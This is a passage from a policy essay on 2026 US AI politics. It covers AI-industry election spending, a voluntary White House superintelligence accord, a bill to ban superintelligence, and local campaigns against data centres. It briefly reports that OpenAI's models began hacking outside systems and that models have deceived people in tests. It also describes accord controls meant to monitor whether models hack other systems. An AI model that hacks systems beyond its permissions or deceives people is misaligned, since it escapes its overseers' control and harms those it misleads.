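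On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, who got 39% of the vote. No AI company had spent heavily on Lasher. In his victory speech, he told the two companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

Too many things influenced the election for its result to show whether the industry's money beat Bores. Without the attacks he might have done better, or he might have remained an obscure local politician with much less money and attention. Anthropic's support may also have lost him votes, if people disliked seeing an AI company choose their representative. Lasher, meanwhile, had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, who had once employed him.

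The effect on policy is easier to judge, and it was very small because both the winner and the loser wanted to regulate AI. Leading the Future spent $8 million, and the winner was still an opponent who owed it nothing. Public First spent even more but could not claim to have elected a champion of regulation.

Kovacevich thinks both networks were really addressing other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they regulated AI without the industry's agreement, and Public First wanted them to expect help. Such a threat could work even if the attacks never defeat anyone, because a state legislator might decide not to write a bill, and election results wouldn't show that.

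The threat is limited, though, because at $8 million per target, $100 million pays for about 12 campaigns, and the United States has 535 members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators. Most of them could vote for an AI law with little risk of becoming a target. The few who write strong bills face a much greater risk, so the threat could still prevent laws by discouraging legislators from writing them. A better test of this than Bores's result would be whether fewer legislators sponsor such bills in 2027 than in 2025, after allowing for other developments in AI.

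### The November midterms

After the primary, the networks became more cautious. Shortly before the November elections, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and the prospect of losing their jobs. Donors may also have preferred safe seats for another reason. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, the model for the AI groups, give modest sums to candidates who are sure to win, which rewards friends and lets the groups boast of a high success rate.

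Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. At least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole election cycle. The competitive November race they spent the most on was in South Carolina, where they backed Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

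The table lists some of the closer races, with figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran advertisements promoting AI. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI group's spending | Republican candidate's result |
|---|---|---|
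| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her in November | Lost |
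| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Won |

Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million. Republicans mostly lost whether the AI group backing them wanted looser or stronger rules. The groups that backed Republicans therefore lost largely because Republicans did badly that night, so their losses are weak evidence that voters were punishing the AI industry.

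Journalists disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the results better, because the swing to the Democrats reached states where AI had hardly been an issue. The ballot measures are better evidence about AI itself, because voters were deciding only about data centres. They voted against data centres in 40 of the 41 measures.

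The spending had so little effect that Altman said in October AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors can easily afford to give more. The whole $79 million is about a ten-thousandth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

### What the White House asks of companies

Congress passed nothing to restrict AI, but in June 2026 the president issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement.

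In practice, officials had more power than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing.

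Like Anthropic's later pause on releases, these delays probably did little to slow progress towards superintelligence. But the government took two of the world's best models off the market under powers it already had, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop AI. Voters had little to do with this. They can't easily judge the framework either, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, The Information reported.

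The voluntary accord of 29 September, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, asks for even less. Trump signed it with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Sundar Pichai of Google. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, including whether it hacks other systems.
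2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. A committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord has no legal force and includes no request to slow down, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes the president's praise for "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

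The main weakness of self-policing became obvious the same day, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, there would be more such warnings and they would go to the board, which is an improvement, but directors could ignore them without breaking the law. A public promise still has some value, because shareholders could sue a listed company that falsely told investors that independent auditors were checking its models.

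The European Union has much stronger powers. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it does little about a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories.

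Public pressure doesn't explain Europe's stricter law very well. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots, and members of the European Parliament pressed for rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace those rules with self-regulation, partly to protect their own start-ups. They failed, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act after companies complained. European companies also lobby, sometimes successfully, but they had to weaken an existing law, while American companies only had to prevent one.

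### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the first federal bill discussed here that would clearly affect the pace of AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the legal right to exist.

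Under the bill, a system would count as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The bill's wording about human performance is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because it doesn't mention the *best* humans or *virtually all* tasks. Today's models arguably already match an ordinary person across a broad range of tasks, so a strict judge might find that companies are selling superintelligence now. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing models have deceived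 people in tests. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want it to ban today's models. Congress would need to tighten the definitions, or the new department would have to decide what the ban covered.

Some employees of frontier companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and also wants stricter rules, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", though his group later joined the lawsuit that asks a judge to stop frontier development.

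The bill had almost no chance in the Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless that Congress passes it first. Sanders and Casar were still promoting it on 1 December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and can introduce it again. Democrats plan many other bills on AI and data centres, as AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports. But before the election Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even if all of them voted for the ban, it would need another

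67 − 56 = 11 senators and 290 − 261 = 29 representatives

from outside the party to survive a veto. It would need four of those senators just to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. It wouldn't get all the Democrats either, since many prefer milder rules.

A bill this unlikely could still be worth supporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 1% chance of becoming law and would then delay superintelligence by two years. The expected delay is

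0.01 × 730 days ≈ 7 days,

which is more than the two or three days that Lifland estimates for Anthropic's six-week training delay. A single supporter is responsible for only a tiny part of that 1%, and the delay would be shorter if Chinese developers caught up during the pause.

### How much voters move officials

People who doubt that voters matter can point to most of this history. The governors of California and New York removed the strongest parts of their states' bills, and the president let companies police themselves. Polls show that most Americans want AI to slow down, but few seem to choose a candidate for that reason, which would let politicians safely ignore that opinion.

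An issue can matter in a close election even if few people consider it a high priority. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin changes by two percentage points, because one side loses what the other gains. That is enough to decide plenty of races. But the candidates must also differ on AI, which is a harder condition to meet. In Manhattan, voters who cared about AI safety could choose between two men who both promised it, and in many other places neither candidate has said much about it.

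Officials have also changed position. Blackburn abandoned her agreement with Cruz in about a day. Newsom signed an AI safety law a year after vetoing one, although he had shifted much less than the bill's supporters had. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, called in September for an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards. In each case voters were only one of several influences, and none of the officials had to give up much. Blackburn protected laws that her state already had, and Newsom's law had Anthropic's support. No American official has yet responded to voters' demands by forcing frontier companies to train more slowly.

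The new Congress will be a harder test for Democrats, because they will be able to pass bills that companies dislike and can no longer blame a Republican majority. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), Steinhauser said he hoped both parties would support two milder bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, as Republicans did when they put the ban on state AI laws into his tax bill. The annual defence bill is the obvious candidate. Trump vetoed that year's version in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with many Republican votes.

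## Residents who oppose data centres

Local councils have stopped AI companies from building data centres, although Congress hasn't made any AI company slow down. A large AI data centre needs plenty of land, a grid connection of 100 megawatts (MW) or more, cooling equipment that may use a lot of water, and usually permits for backup generators. In most of the United States, an elected council or county board decides whether farmland can become industrial land, and state agencies rule on power contracts and air pollution. A company can't legally build without these permissions, whereas it can ignore a national petition.

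A planning vote applies to only one place, though. Its effect on superintelligence depends on whether the company can build somewhere else.

### Counts of blocked projects

Three organisations publish counts of data centre projects that were delayed or stopped, and each uses different criteria. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, includes projects that local opposition delayed but did not stop. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of the year, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) covers the second. Heatmap Pro, a paid service of a climate news site, counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. Its staff survey public officials and read regulatory filings and local news, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct,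 counts projects that stopped because of community opposition, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). The 2025 figures in the table come from Fortune (2026) and CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*.

| Count | Period | Projects | Size | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
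| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts | Cancelled |
| Heatmap Pro | 2026 to early October | Not given | $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Heatmap attributes about $130 billion of its total to the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same months. It thinks even that is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But these sums are only announced plans, and a project cancelled after protests may have failed because it had no tenant or no power. Data Center Watch and Heatmap also sell detailed data on opposition, which would be worth less if opposition had little effect.

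Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 cancelled projects in Relae's count and ended four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, compared with about 40% in its earlier review, which Gizmodo reported.

### Local bans and statewide pauses

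In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban data-centre construction for a year, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (2026). Three Indiana counties also suspended development that year. By June 2026 local governments had passed more than 300 bans and moratoriums, most of them in the previous six months (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By August more than 500 towns and counties had blocked or restricted data centres, a count that includes rules milder than a ban (Stan, 2026, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*).

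*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026, including those in the November midterms. Six days after the midterms, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to the end of June 2027.

States have been slower. Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on sites above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay. New York became the first state with a moratorium in July 2026. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* describes how Governor Hochul paused projects that need more than 50 MW, enough for roughly 36,000 H100 chips, by withholding state environmental permits for up to a year. She had just vetoed a stricter bill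 with a 20 MW threshold (Uptime Institute, 2026). She gave electricity bills and the environment as her reasons for the pause. She seems to have been more willing to pause data centres than to ban the release of dangerous AI models, since seven months earlier she had insisted on removing such a ban from the RAISE Act.

In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, halted approvals for data centres seeking to join the state's power grid until officials had audited them (FOX 4, *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*, 2026). Developers had requested connections for more than 1,800 projects, and the grid operator was evaluating requests for 474 gigawatts (GW), according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). That is almost six times the 82.3 GW that S&P Global expects all data centres in the United States to draw in 2026,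 so most of those projects were never likely to be built, and the pause is smaller than it sounds. An audit that removes speculative requests could even shorten the queue for serious ones.

### Caledonia and Saline Township

In 2025 Microsoft wanted to build a data centre on 244 acres of farmland in Caledonia, a village in Wisconsin. The land needed rezoning, so the village board could block the plan. Neighbours organised against it and objected at public hearings. Microsoft withdrew in October, a few months after the plan became public and before the board's final vote, citing community feedback.

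Microsoft said it would look for another site in the area. In January 2026 the next village to the south, Mount Pleasant, approved Microsoft's plans for 15 more data centres. The company was already building one of its largest AI data centres there and might have expanded anyway, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Caledonia project moved or was dropped. The residents kept their farmland, but Microsoft continued to add AI capacity a few miles away.

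Developers with fewer alternatives may give up altogether. One withdrew a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and zoning changes (Fortune, 2026).

On 10 September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres for the developer Related Digital, after residents had packed its meetings. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued. Michigan law doesn't let a township entirely exclude a legitimate land use for which there is a need, and a small township can't easily pay for a long case against a company with billions of dollars. The board settled in October, letting the project proceed in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for local causes such as fire services and farmland preservation.

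Two weeks after the settlement, OpenAI and Oracle announced that the site was for them. It should draw more than a gigawatt, over half of what OpenAI's data centres drew in total at the end of 2025. State regulators approved the power contracts that December. Local opponents had won their vote and delayed one of the most important sites in frontier AI by about a month.

Other developers have noticed that suing works. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* describes lawsuits against local bans, including one in Hill County, Texas. Sometimes a threat is enough, as in nearby Hood County, where commissioners rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator warned them that they had no authority to pass one and might face legal action.

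### How much computing power the frontier loses

The biggest technology companies expect to spend over $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, so Heatmap's $260 billion of cancellations looks like a loss of about a third. That overstates it. Companies would have spent the $260 billion over several years, might never have finished some of the projects, and can build others elsewhere. A better estimate is

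lost investment = cancelled investment × chance the project would have been built × share not replaced elsewhere.

Nobody has measured what share of the cancelled projects would have been built, or what share of those will be replaced. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expects only about 10% of the projects now under way to be completed. If the same share of the cancelled projects would have been built, and companies replace half of those (a guess), the loss is $260 billion × 0.1 × 0.5 = $13 billion, or 1.6% of a year's spending. If half would have been built and companies replace only a fifth of those, the loss is $260 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 = $104 billion, or 13%.

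Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a project-by-project analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip and data-centre industries. SemiAnalysis found that about 21 GW of planned capacity lies in areas with moratoriums, but that the bans are likely to delay only three projects. Those projects total 2.3 GW, or 6% of the 38 GW that it expects to come online in 2027. Most bans fail to delay a project because the site lies outside the area they cover, the developer already has its permits, or the ban will expire before the developer needs them. The estimate leaves out a Texas pause and any project that a council refused without a moratorium, so it probably understates the total effect of local opposition.

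The website Live in the Future attributes a much higher estimate to Bernstein Research, that opposition has "stranded" 38 GW of projects. But the same page puts all American data centres at about 15 GW, which is hard to reconcile with S&P Global's figure. Stranded projects may also still go ahead.

These percentages can be turned into time. If AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson estimates, a company that ends up with less than it planned has to wait

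days = 365 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)) ÷ ln(3.3)

to catch up. A loss of 1.6% costs about 5 days, 6% costs 19 days and 13% costs 43 days. If better methods also cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, AI abilities slip by only about half as long. So local opposition has probably delayed the frontier by somewhere between a few days and three weeks. This is a rough calculation, but even its low end is similar to Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week training delay.

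Frontier companies may lose less than this, because in a shortage of sites they can outbid smaller developers and advertising businesses for the remaining capacity. Companies are also short of more than land. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the data centres due in 2026 could be late, and listed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside opposition. If a company lacks chips or transformers, it loses almost nothing when a site is refused, since the same equipment goes to the next one. Investors don't seem worried either. In May the rating agency Moody's raised its forecast for capital spending by six large data-centre companies to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

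A site can take more than four years from the purchase of land to delivery, according to SemiAnalysis, so most of the sites that will train models in 2027 already have their permits. A council that refuses a permit now mainly reduces capacity in 2028 or later. If AI automates most AI research in 2027, as Jurkovic expects, those refusals come too late to make much difference. If progress takes longer, they could matter more each year, particularly since governments have begun to act before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this trend in places from Alaska to Florida.

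### Bills, water and noise

Residents seldom mention superintelligence. Water was a concern in over 40% of the disputes Heatmap reviewed for 2025, and opponents also often cited electricity use, higher power prices and noise. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, complained that the utility's customers, not the developer, pay for new infrastructure.

Their influence on the pace of AI is therefore mostly unintended, but that doesn't reduce it, because no models can be trained in a data centre that is never built. Since the campaigns are mostly not about slowing AI, they can also recruit people who like chatbots or have never heard of recursive self-improvement. By mid-2026 Data Center Watch had found 843 opposition groups in 49 states, and one petition against a project in Tennessee had over 500,000 signatures, almost four times as many as the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

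But a company can often meet these objections without slowing down. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex a site that would have used a lot of water. The developer switched to a design that needs very little water for cooling and continued the project outside the city limits. The $14 million in Saline Township was about 0.2% of the project's announced cost of $7 billion. Chang notes that some councils pass a moratorium in order to negotiate for such benefits, and Hochul's order came with a plan to win communities millions of dollars from new development. Residents who are worried about bills should count these concessions as victories, but someone who wants to delay superintelligence gains only the weeks spent negotiating.

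Local opposition is also indiscriminate. A council usually can't tell whether a data centre will train a frontier model, run a hospital's software or stream films, and it has no reason to treat a careful developer differently from a reckless one.

Some politicians and campaigners have tried to unite the two causes. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards for AI itself, though Bisnow thought it unlikely to become law. Sanders later co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, and climate activists helped to organise October's walkouts. These alliances are between national figures, and there is little sign that neighbourhood groups have taken up superintelligence as a cause. The two sides' aims also differ, since many residents would be satisfied if the data centre were built in another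 county, which would not address safety campaigners' concerns.

### Where refused projects go

The federal government wants more data centres. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large ones and offer federal land for them, where local zoning has much less force. In September 2026 he said that AI companies would make "massive contributions to communities", and that the only reason to oppose data centres was a wish to "end up being backwards and poor" (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)).

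A data centre can pay a rural county a lot of property tax, though it employs few people once it is running. The places that most need the money may also be the least able to bargain. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that metropolitan areas had passed most of the bans, while two-thirds of new facilities were going to rural areas. Cheap land and available power would draw developers there anyway, so this doesn't prove that city bans pushed them out. But a suburb with lawyers among its residents can fight a project for longer than a township that has to settle within weeks.

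Data centres can burden the people who live near them, as in Memphis. Musk's AI company built its Colossus data centre there in 2024, near a poor and mostly Black neighbourhood, and ran dozens of gas turbines before it had air permits for any of them. Residents and civil rights groups protested, and in July 2025 the county gave the company a permit for 15 turbines. The company put turbines for its second large site in the area just across the state line in Mississippi. Memphis has since paused new data centres, but by then Colossus was already training models.

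Refusals can also move data centres abroad. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, mainly to save electricity and land, and didn't fully resume until 2022. Developers went to Johor, the poorer Malaysian state across the strait, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. American companies can also build abroad. OpenAI is helping to develop a huge site in Abu Dhabi, where residents have no council that could vote it down.

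A national moratorium would at least stop developers from playing counties off against each other. Some leading House Democrats asked for one after the midterms, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the committee that decides which bills reach a vote. It could drive more projects overseas, but those projects would still need American chips, which the US government, unlike a county board, can refuse to license for export.
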